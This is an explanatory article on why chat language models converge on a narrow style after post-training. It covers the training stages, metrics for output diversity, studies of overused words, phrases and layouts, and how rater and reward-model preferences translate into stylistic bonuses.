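# Stylistic homogenisation in language models after reinforcement learning

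## How chat models are trained, and how sameness in their writing is measured

Stylistic homogenisation is the tendency of AI chat systems to write in a narrow range of ways, with the same favourite words, sentence patterns, layouts and steps of reasoning, whether or not these fit the request. Systems such as ChatGPT use large language models, which are programs that produce text piece by piece from probabilities learned in training. The main suspected cause of homogenisation is reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Testing this requires knowing what each stage of training rewards and how sameness is defined and measured.

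### One prompt through the training stages

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program then draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, temperature 0.5 raises the first to about 0.99, and temperature 2 lowers it to 0.75. The same model's output can therefore be more or less varied depending on how one samples from it.

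*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, uses the example question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good choice for following this example through training because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) published the data and intermediate models for every stage.

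In pretraining, the model is trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code and academic papers to predict the next token. Style matters as much as fact in this task, but no style is preferred, so the model should predict that a forum post will continue like a forum post. The resulting base model may answer the sleep question or just add four more questions of the same sort. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then runs on into executive orders and calendar trivia, while the fully trained Tülu 3 405B replies in two tidy sentences. The boundary between base training and later training is not entirely clear, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in a later 100-billion-token phase of base training.

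Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a question with an example answer and raises the probability of each token in that answer. Bullets and opening phrases count as much as the content, so SFT gives the model a strong signal to adopt whatever style the examples have. For Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons before it answers, other models generated most of the example answers. Among about 2.3 million examples, the chat answers came from DeepSeek R1 and much of the mathematics and code came from QwQ-32B.

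In preference tuning, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. For a question about sleep, one answer might be a plain sentence of advice and the other a page with headings and lists. The judgement applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show whether the advice or the formatting decided the choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to many such judgements, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer that tends to be preferred. The model in training, called the policy, then writes its own answers, called rollouts. The reward model scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and directly widens the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers. Lambert describes preference tuning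 as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify. Olmo 3 Think used DPO on 200,000 pairs with an unusual shortcut. A large Qwen model wrote the preferred answers and a very small one wrote the rejected answers, so the training also teaches any prose habits that distinguish the large model from the small one.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is designed for prompts whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or a request for a reply under fifty words, so the sleep question does not really belong in it. In Olmo 3, a mathematics answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, code has to pass tests, and an answer with formal constraints scores 1 only if it meets them all. The optimiser compares each rollout's reward with the average for a group of rollouts on the same prompt. A mathematics check ignores style,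 but every token in a rollout gets the same credit, including the phrasing. About 21,000 of the roughly 105,000 prompts in this stage were general chat, which could include the sleep question. A Qwen model judged the responses to these prompts and gave each a quality score between 0 and 1, so its scores could favour some styles of prose.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy trained to maximise its scores can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore often penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model it started from. A coefficient, beta, sets the strength of this KL penalty. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the usual setup, in which the SFT model is the reference. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019),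 an early application, the penalty kept some randomness in the policy and kept the text within the range where the reward model was reliable. Where people judged only style, it also kept the writing coherent and on topic. The best possible policy under such a penalty is the reference model's distribution reweighted by reward, so the reference model's habits still influence the trained model's writing. Ettinger and colleagues left the penalty out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning and report no instability as a result.

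### Four kinds of sameness

The complaint that chat models "all sound the same" can refer to four different things. A model may repeat itself within an answer (within-answer repetition), give nearly the same answer each time it is asked the same question (per-prompt similarity), or answer different prompts in similar ways, such as opening a eulogy and a product description with the same phrase (cross-prompt similarity). Models from different companies may also give nearly the same answers (cross-model similarity). Each of these can involve wording, structure or meaning.

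Similarity within a model, between models and across prompts need not change together. For example, if one model always answers Lisbon when asked for a city to visit and another always answers Kyoto, two answers from the same model always match and two answers from different models never do. If both are then retrained to name each city half the time, matches within a model fall from 100% to 50%, while matches between the models rise from zero to 50%. Whether the pair has become more homogeneous depends on which comparison one uses. Similarity across prompts could change independently of both, for instance if each model started using the phrase "more than just" in answers about cities, soups and novels alike.

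A person who asks each question only once will not notice per-prompt similarity, but will probably notice a verbal tic that appears in every conversation. Per-prompt similarity matters more than tics to someone who wants twenty story ideas, or who samples many solutions and takes a majority vote.

### The measures, on four short answers

Suppose we ask two invented models "What should I do on a rainy Sunday?" and draw four answers from each. Model A gives "Read a book", "Bake a cake", "Take a bath" and "Call a friend". Model B gives "Read a book", "Open some novel", "Enjoy good fiction" and "Try reading stories".

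The oldest measure in common use is Distinct-n, the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) divided by the total number. Model A uses twelve words, four of which are "a", so it has nine different words and a Distinct-1 of 9/12, or 0.75. Model B repeats no words, so it scores 1. Counting n-grams can miss a template completely. Both models score 1 on pairs of words, even though all of Model A's answers consist of a verb followed by "a" and a noun.

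Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer, because any writer has to reuse common words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction, the expectation-adjusted version or EAD. It divides the number of different words, N, by the number one would expect from drawing C words at random out of a vocabulary of V equally likely words:

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

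With Liu and colleagues' vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the expected number of distinct words in a twelve-word text is almost twelve, so EAD is almost equal to Distinct-1. For 30,000 words the expected number is about 19,100, so the correction is large. Liu and colleagues compared both measures with crowdworkers' ratings of ten dialogue systems. EAD's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.62 on everyday conversations, against 0.42 for Distinct, and 0.65 on film subtitles, against 0.62. They also found that EAD declined on longer Twitter texts, so *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) is too generous in calling it length-independent.

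Researchers use sentence embeddings to compare the meanings of answers. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two answers is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Mean pairwise similarity is the average over all pairs of answers. Many papers report one minus this average and call it distance. If every pair of Model A's answers has a similarity of 0.2 and every pair of Model B's has 0.8, the mean distance is 0.8 for Model A and 0.2 for Model B.

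The Vendi score (Friedman and Dieng, 2022, *The Vendi Score*) converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. To compute it, one puts the similarities of n answers in an n-by-n table, divides by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which show how the variety splits over independent directions. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), which ranges from 1 for identical answers to n for wholly unrelated ones. Model A's eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so its score is 3.79. Model B's are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, so its score is 1.80.

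| Measure | Model A: four ideas | Model B: one idea, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EAD (single words) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Entropy of the words, in bits | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score (maximum 4) | 3.79 | 1.80 |

Model B uses more varied words than the other model, but its ideas are much less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found a similar pattern in a real model in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which drew sixteen stories per prompt from Olmo 3 at different stages. Between the base model and the finished Think model, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They interpret this as the trained model finding varied words for the same content. Part of the rise in EAD may instead come from the base model's sampling temperature.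 EAD is sensitive to repetition within an answer as well as between answers, and Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model at temperature 0.6, although its developers recommend 1.0. A base model that loops at low temperature would score badly on EAD however different its stories were.

Friedman and Dieng object that the average distance between embeddings levels off as variety grows. If a large sample is split equally among groups with unrelated meanings, increasing the number of groups from two to four to eight raises the average distance from 0.5 to 0.75 to about 0.88, while the Vendi score rises from 2 to 4 to 8. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items, separately varying the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread across them and how much the topics differed. They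 advise against average pairwise distance, the most popular measure. On Wikipedia sentences, its agreement with the true ordering dropped to about half of what it had been on simulated data. The Vendi score did better, and a graph-based entropy measure did best overall. The ranking changed with the embedding model, and an embedding built to capture style could not detect differences in meaning. Su and colleagues tested only single sentences in very large sets, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to sixteen long answers from a chat model, but results based on average distance alone deserve some caution.

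Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. An even choice among four options has an entropy of 2 bits, while a choice that goes one way 99% of the time has about 0.08. Researchers apply entropy to two easily confused things. The first is the frequency of words in finished answers, as in the table above and in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025). The second is the model's own probabilities for the next token, where entropy shows how concentrated its predictions are before sampling. For chains of reasoning, researchers also use mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the problem.

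To find the particular words a model overuses, which none of these measures identify, one counts each word's occurrences per million words and compares the rate with a baseline. In an invented example, a model that uses "tapestry" 60 times in 400,000 words has a rate of 150 per million, thirty times the rate of people who use it 5 times per million in the same kind of text. The result depends largely on the baseline. A comparison with human text includes oddities the model picked up at any stage, including pretraining, while a comparison with the base model's text isolates what came afterwards. The genre also has to match, or the comparison will mostly reflect differences between genres, such as essays and chat.

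### Where the concern came from

The worry reached a wide audience in November 2022 through Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post by the pseudonymous researcher janus. The term "mode collapse" already described the failure of image generators that produce only a few kinds of picture. janus compared davinci, OpenAI's base GPT-3 model, with text-davinci-002, a later version that followed instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply each time, saying that there was no one answer, and often assigned more than 99% probability to each successive token. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci only slightly favoured 42. When janus rewrote part of an answer, the text that followed often returned to the original ending.

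The obvious remedy was to raise the temperature, and janus tried it. At 1.4 the text changed little, and at 1.9 it became nonsense before it became interestingly different. The writer Gwern, who collected essays and papers under the heading *Generative AI mode collapse*, calls temperature useless on such models, which overstates what janus saw. Gwern argues more persuasively that the problem persists because the default answer really does improve, and the loss shows only across many outputs, which a casual user never compares.

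*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by janus, originally blamed RLHF in its title. It now opens with a correction saying that text-davinci-002 had not been through RLHF. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, so the best-known early evidence against reinforcement learning came from supervised training. A reply on the forum, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, took mode collapse to mean a sharp drop in the entropy of the model's outputs and reported that it was stronger in text-davinci-002 than under RLHF.

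## The recurring words, phrases and layouts of deployed models

### Single words

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared the vocabulary of humans and models continuing the same texts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, which ranged from podcast transcripts and television scripts to academic articles. They gave six models the first passage and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared the results with the second passage, written by the human author. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3, two of them base models. The researchers excluded texts for which at least one model refused or gave an unusable answer, leaving 8,290.

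GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, "tapestry" at 155 times and "intricate" at 119 times. These ratios are so large because people rarely use the words. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's passages, which is at least 460 uses per million words, so the human rate must be around three per million. The 23% is probably the better guide to what a reader notices, since a reader would see the word in about one of every four or five passages on unrelated subjects. Llama 3 70B Instruct also overused some words, such as "unease" at 63 times the human rate and "palpable" at 47, but they appeared in a much smaller share of its passages.

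The base models' lists look quite different. "Deborah" heads the list for Llama 3 8B, at 52 times the human rate, largely because one passage repeats the name 308 times. A reader of the model's other passages would not notice this repetition. Some entries for the tuned models are also artefacts. "Continuation" scores high for the tuned Llamas because they sometimes opened by announcing the continuation of the text.

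GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may not favour the same words and phrases. Models can also overuse ordinary phrases, although the unusual word "delve" gets most of the attention, including experiments on its appeal to raters. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the models' text and 870 times in the human text. These are raw counts, so any difference in size between the two collections would distort the threefold gap.

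### Sentence patterns

Reinhart and colleagues also counted 66 features from a set that the linguist Douglas Biber devised to describe how kinds of text differ. One is the present participial clause. GPT-4o's sentence "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows" contains two, beginning with "leaning" and "evading". GPT-4o used such clauses 5.3 times as often as people did, and nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, 2.1 times as often. It used the passive without a named agent about half as often as people did. The Llama base models stayed much closer to human rates, but their instruction-tuned versions also used more participial clauses and nominalisations than people did. Large and small versions of a model deviated from human rates in much the same ways.

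A classifier using only these features chose the right source out of seven 66% of the time, compared with 14% by guessing. It mistook only 4.2% of model passages for human ones, and most of its errors were between two sizes of the same model. Such classifiers don't transfer well to other genres. When Reinhart and colleagues tried theirs on scientific abstracts, some of them by GPT-3.5, accuracy fell sharply, and the classifiers trained on base-model text did no better than chance. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also reports modest differences between model and human text within scientific prose. Its regression had an AUC of 0.65, meaning it would rank a random model text as more machine-like than a random human text 65% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Negations and adverbial clauses predicted model text, while conjunctions and compounds predicted human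 text.

An earlier method looks for recurring patterns without a predefined list of features. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and searched for sequences of four to eight tags that recur across a collection. "A rich tapestry of" and "a vibrant mix of" share only two words, but both consist of a determiner, an adjective, a noun and a preposition, so they count as one template. In a collection of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, Shaib and colleagues kept the 100 most common templates, the rarest of which occurred four times. English grammar makes some sequences common in all prose, so these counts also need to be compared with counts from human writing.

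### Layout

Linguistic studies tend to discard headings, bullet points and bold type before counting anything. Biber's features cover words and grammar rather than layout. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, removed the markup for emphasis from chat and coding answers and treated every heading, list item and table cell as a sentence boundary. This is a sensible way to study grammar, but it doesn't measure how often a model uses bullet points.

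*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting layouts. In that study, 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were each asked fifty times to write a metaphor about time. Although the prompt asked for one metaphor, 132 of the 750 answers offered a choice of several. Five models produced most of these answers, so this template is typical of particular models.

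A fuller count would give headings, list items and bold words per thousand words for each kind of request. The baseline would be harder to choose than it is for vocabulary, because people rarely format chat messages but often format manuals. The same bulleted answer could look excessive compared with a chat message and ordinary compared with a manual.

### Whole answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence that different models give similar answers. They built Infinity-Chat, a dataset of 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, mostly for creative writing. They selected 100 requests that people had checked were open-ended, collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, and reported 25 of the models in detail. They sampled at temperature 1 from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the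 probability, and compared answers by the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings.

The average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were only a little less similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical mottos. Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the cut-off for unlikely tokens to the model's confidence, but 61.2% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8.

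Randomly paired answers from the whole collection are a weak baseline for judging whether a similarity of 0.8 is high. They scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of the pairs answer different requests and have no topic in common. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a stricter comparison, between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Using the original answers of 43 models, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so a real excess remains, but it is far smaller than the comparison with random pairs suggests. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues concede part of the point, describing the random pairs as a reference for the scale and not as a matched baseline.

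Another statistic from Jiang and colleagues has a similar problem. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. That number would be one if every model had its own distinct answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the choice of model made no difference. Eight is closer to one than to 22, and nobody knows what the number would be for 25 different people.

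Counting ideas directly avoids the trouble with embeddings. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers to a request for a metaphor about time and saw two regions, one for "time is a river" and a smaller one for "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In their own sample, 80.5% of answers used a river and 13.6% a weaver, compared with 90.2% and 3.3% in the original answers. They found one dominant metaphor and a long tail, much of it from the menus, with no substantial second cluster. For a reader this is hardly better than two clusters, because two random answers from the newer sample would both mention a river about 65% of the time.

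Time was a favourable example for Jiang and colleagues because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so they might choose that comparison nearly as often as the models do. Neither team has a figure for how often people choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but dropped it because they suspected most of the submissions came from language models.

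### Structures that do not fit the request

A frequent structure does no harm if the requests call for it. An answer is a misfit when the request specifies one thing and the answer does another. The menus of metaphors are a mild case. The passages that Reinhart and colleagues collected are a stronger case because every prompt contained 500 words in the required style and asked for more of the same. "Tapestry" and "palpable" would be unremarkable in a novel, but GPT-4o also used them in genres where readers wouldn't expect them, such as news and academic prose. Its noun-heavy style appeared even when the sample was informal speech.

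Models also change the style of text that a person has already written when they edit it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), human revisers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Models raised the frequency of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, even for minimal edits. Losing pronouns matters in a personal essay, where the argument often depends on the writer's use of "I".

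Poetry is the example people cite most readily. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, tuned models have refused to write unrhymed verse and have nudged unrhymed verse towards rhyme. It gives no figures, but the claim would be easy to test by comparing how many lines rhyme when a tuned model is asked for blank verse and when a base model continues an unrhymed poem.

The most direct measurements of misfit concern a single figure of speech, epanorthosis, in which a speaker corrects what he has just said. An example is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted its emphatic forms ("not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y.") in English texts by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude and in human texts ranging from Wikipedia to presidential addresses. The models wrote from neutral prompts that never mentioned the figure.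 The table gives uses per 10,000 words and the probability that shuffling the human and model labels at random would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

| Genre | People | Models | Models / people | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Encyclopedic prose | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
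| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The models used the figure about twice as often as people did in speeches, but only about a fifth as often in informal answers. A raw total across all genres would have hidden both differences. The two larger models accounted for the excess in speeches, using the figure 37 and 46 times, while the smallest used it 15 times, the same as people.

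These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Correcting for seven tests lowers the significance threshold to about 0.007, and Boggia acknowledges that neither result would meet it. There were only 17 to 28 model passages per genre, and most of the human speeches are at least a century old.

In any such count, the detector is arguably a bigger concern than the sample, because it picks up ordinary contrasts along with genuine corrections.

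When Boggia and a second annotator checked an Italian version of the detector by hand, 82% of its hits in model text were genuine, but only 17% of those in human text were. No such check has been done on the English version. If it had the same error rates, the true figures for informal answers would be about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for models, and the underuse would almost vanish. In oratory they would be about 2.5 and 27, a much larger excess than the published one. This correction is rough because it applies pooled error rates from Italian to English and ignores cases the detector missed. Still, it makes the finding of overuse in speeches safer than that of underuse in informal answers.

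### Turning one habit down

Boggia then tried to reduce the construction in Italian, where human rates are roughly 14 uses per 10,000 words in oratory and 12 in argument. The simplest method was a one-line instruction to write affirmatively and avoid the construction. Across the three Claude models, it cut the rate from 39.6 to 10.9 in oratory and from 56.9 to 17.2 in argument. In promotional text the rate fell from 32.3 to 16.8, which could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Boggia describes the result as a return to roughly the human rate, but this is true only of the average across models. The two larger models stopped using the construction altogether, while the smallest halved its use.

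Two other methods also need no training. Choosing whichever of six candidate answers had the fewest instances lowered the overall rate from 59.9 to 20.9, and having the model rewrite its draft lowered the rate to zero.

Boggia trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain answers raised the rate slightly, from 60.3 to 68.9, even though the model had learned to rank the training pairs correctly. Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain answers cut it from 75.4 to 1.7. The two attempts differed in data and settings as well as in method, so they don't show how well DPO works in general.

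An adapter's effect can also be scaled. In argumentative text, the rate was 12.3 at three-quarters strength, almost exactly the human figure, and zero at full strength. In promotional text, however, the rate rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at one-quarter strength before it fell. These are small pilots, and Boggia checked the content of the answers only informally, so it is unknown how much meaning was lost.

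### Rare words can be stock words

Clark and colleagues found that models tend to use unusual wording, although a narrowing vocabulary might suggest that they fall back on common words. They collected 120 chats, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They measured features that psycholinguists associate with difficult reading, including the rate of word pairs that never occur in a reference corpus, denominal verbs (nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"), and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail".

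All nine frontier and near-frontier models used rare word sequences and inanimate subjects more often than people did. For these features, however, the human texts were only well-graded essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, and adult writers might well have come closer to the models.

For a second comparison, which needs no human-written text, Clark and colleagues translated every sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have used a plainer wording. Rare sequences, denominal verbs and inanimate subjects mostly became rarer. Machine translation favours frequent forms whatever the input, so human prose would presumably lose some rare sequences too. But text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model changed little, which suggests that translation alone does not explain the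 result.

This is consistent with the finding in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* that people use a larger vocabulary of words and phrases than models do, because a model can repeat a small set of expressions that are rare in other people's text. Clark and colleagues' example of an unattested word pair comes from a sentence about a test "verified red against the original", and Claude Opus 5 used it four times in one coding conversation. "Tapestry" was also rare, at three uses per million words. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* makes a similar point about "Claudish", a nickname for the English of Claude Code and other coding agents. Its terms already exist in software engineering, but it is distinctive in how often it uses them, how it combines them and how compressed it is. The claim that models' language has narrowed is therefore correct if it means that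 they use fewer different expressions, each more often, but not if it means that the expressions are plainer.

These habits can also change between releases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and in eight of them the 95% intervals did not overlap.

Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code rewards compression, and they tested whether such a pressure could work. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. A correct sentence earned a reward of 1, less a penalty λ for each token. Many sentences had two correct versions, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy's preference for the short version s over the long version l is

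log [π(s)/π(l)] = log [π_ref(s)/π_ref(l)] + λΔ/β

where π_ref is the reference model and Δ is the number of tokens saved. Suppose the reference model uses both versions equally often and dropping "that" saves one token. With β at 0.04, a penalty of 0.01 per token raises the short version's share to 56%, and a penalty of 0.1 raises it to 92%. Without a KL penalty nothing stops the drift except the end of training.

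In the experiment, every run with a length penalty and no KL penalty settled almost entirely on the short version. The preference carried over to other constructions with an optional "that", but hardly at all to unrelated ones. In runs with neither penalty, the share of short versions ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed, so some runs acquired a rigid habit that the reward had not favoured. The experiment used a toy task and a small model, so it shows only that the mechanism is possible.

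### Exposure, and the comparison with one author

The policy writer Dean Ball and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon have objected that readers tire of mannerisms through exposure. Few people read as much of any one author as they do of a chatbot, and a favourite novelist might grate just as badly if they read that much of the novelist's work.

The word counts are not enough to answer this, because their human baseline pools many authors. If each of a thousand writers had a pet word that he used a thousand times per million words and nobody else used, the pooled rate of each word would be one per million, and every writer would overuse his own word by a factor of a thousand. Against that baseline, GPT-4o's factor of 155 for "tapestry" might not be unusual.

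A fair test would compare a model with individual authors, using the same amount of text from each in the same genres. It would measure how often their characteristic phrases recur and how far these spread into genres where they don't belong. It would also give readers equal amounts of unlabelled text from one author and one model, and record how irritated they become as they read more. If the objection is right, irritation should rise similarly for both.

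Some existing work partly addresses whether a model's style varies less than one person's. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides the distance between model and human prose by the ordinary variation between two consecutive passages of human text, which allows for variation within a writer's own work. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed distinct clusters on a map of style, and some models had a wider range than others. This fits a linguist's view in Scientific American that each chatbot has an idiolect, a personal way of writing, as people do. But the study's analysis puts all the human authors into one class, so it cannot show whether a model's range is narrower than one person's.

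Repeated exposure could explain why a harmless phrase becomes annoying. It cannot explain why a list of options is annoying when the prompt asked for one metaphor, since the list doesn't fit the request even on first reading. It also does little to explain why models from different companies choose the same river metaphor.

### What finished text cannot reveal about training

Boggia attributes the "not X, but Y" habit mainly to promotional prose in the training data and to RLHF, arguing that raters like confident phrasing. He cannot test this explanation with his measurements because all three models come from one developer and share one post-training process, and he had no base model to compare them with.

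Reinhart and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with their base versions and found that much of Llama 3's peculiar style arises after pretraining. But their term "instruction tuning" covers everything Meta did after that point, and they say they cannot determine the cause more precisely without public documentation. GPT-4o has no public base model to compare. Jiang and colleagues face a similar problem in explaining why DeepSeek's answers resemble OpenAI's. The cause could be shared data or training on other models' output, but the developers have not disclosed enough to tell. Separating the effects of the training stages requires a model with a public copy from each stage, such as Olmo 3.

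## How raters and reward models come to favour particular words and formats

### From a choice to a price

To turn preference judgements into a score, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for rating competitors by the results of their contests. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, write the probability that answer R₁ beats answer R₂ on a prompt Q as

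P(R₁ beats R₂) = σ(r(Q, R₁) − r(Q, R₂))

where r is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its gaps make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, the training data for many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could detect only whether an answer contains a list would best fit these choices by adding log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, to the score of any answer with one. In the equivalent comparisons for jargon, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, which would give a bonus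 of 0.18.

Lists could win just as often, and receive the same 0.64, even if annotators ignored layout and always picked the more accurate answer. This would happen if the stronger models in the data used more lists and made fewer mistakes. A reward model that could check accuracy perfectly would not need the list as a clue. Real reward models detect some kinds of quality and miss others, so the reward for a word or format depends partly on what raters like and partly on what the reward model cannot verify.

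### "Delve", "nuanced" and the people who rate them

The best-known test of this explanation concerns vocabulary. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did and that had become much more frequent in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. The words were not unusually common in likely training texts. They were also not especially common in any national variety of English, which counts against the popular theory that "delve" came from the English of African annotators.

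They then measured how predictable the abstracts were for two versions of Llama 2. For the base model, human and ChatGPT abstracts had nearly the same entropy per word (1.616 and 1.633). For the chat version, ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable (0.886, against 1.051 for human ones). Either RLHF or supervised fine-tuning could explain this, and the difference may have little to do with the 21 words. The rating experiment was inconclusive. Participants in India slightly preferred abstracts without the words (p = 0.174), mainly because they disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence.

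Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. They had Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct each continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020, producing more than two million words per model. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model's text to 51.4 in the Instruct model's, "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. These rates are more informative than the percentage increases, since the 8,342% for "nuanced" starts from one or two occurrences. "Radar" also made the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar. But the overall pattern is solid. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more frequent in Instruct's text than in the human-written second halves.

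To see whether people prefer such words, Juzek and Ward had Llama Instruct use keywords to write 500 abstracts for each of 50 papers. They removed abstracts containing notorious words such as "realm" and kept only those of 90 to 110 words. They scored each abstract by adding up the percentage increases of its words and dividing by 1,000, so one use of "nuanced" adds 8.3. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring abstracts for each paper, then kept 30 pairs with large score gaps and matching lengths. The high-scoring abstracts in these pairs averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

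The study recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire annotators in the Global South. It excluded 46.8% of these participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings. Raters preferred the version with more model-favoured words 52.4% of the time. Together, those words raised a text's Bradley-Terry score by about 0.10 relative to the plainer version.

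Juzek and Ward report this result as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats the ratings as independent. They were not, because each remaining participant gave about 19 ratings and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, but its z-value of 33.2 compares that share with zero instead of 50%. Dividing 0.524 by 33.2 gives a standard error of about 0.016, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 56% and includes an even split. The experiment therefore suggests a small preference but does not establish that it would hold for other raters and abstracts.

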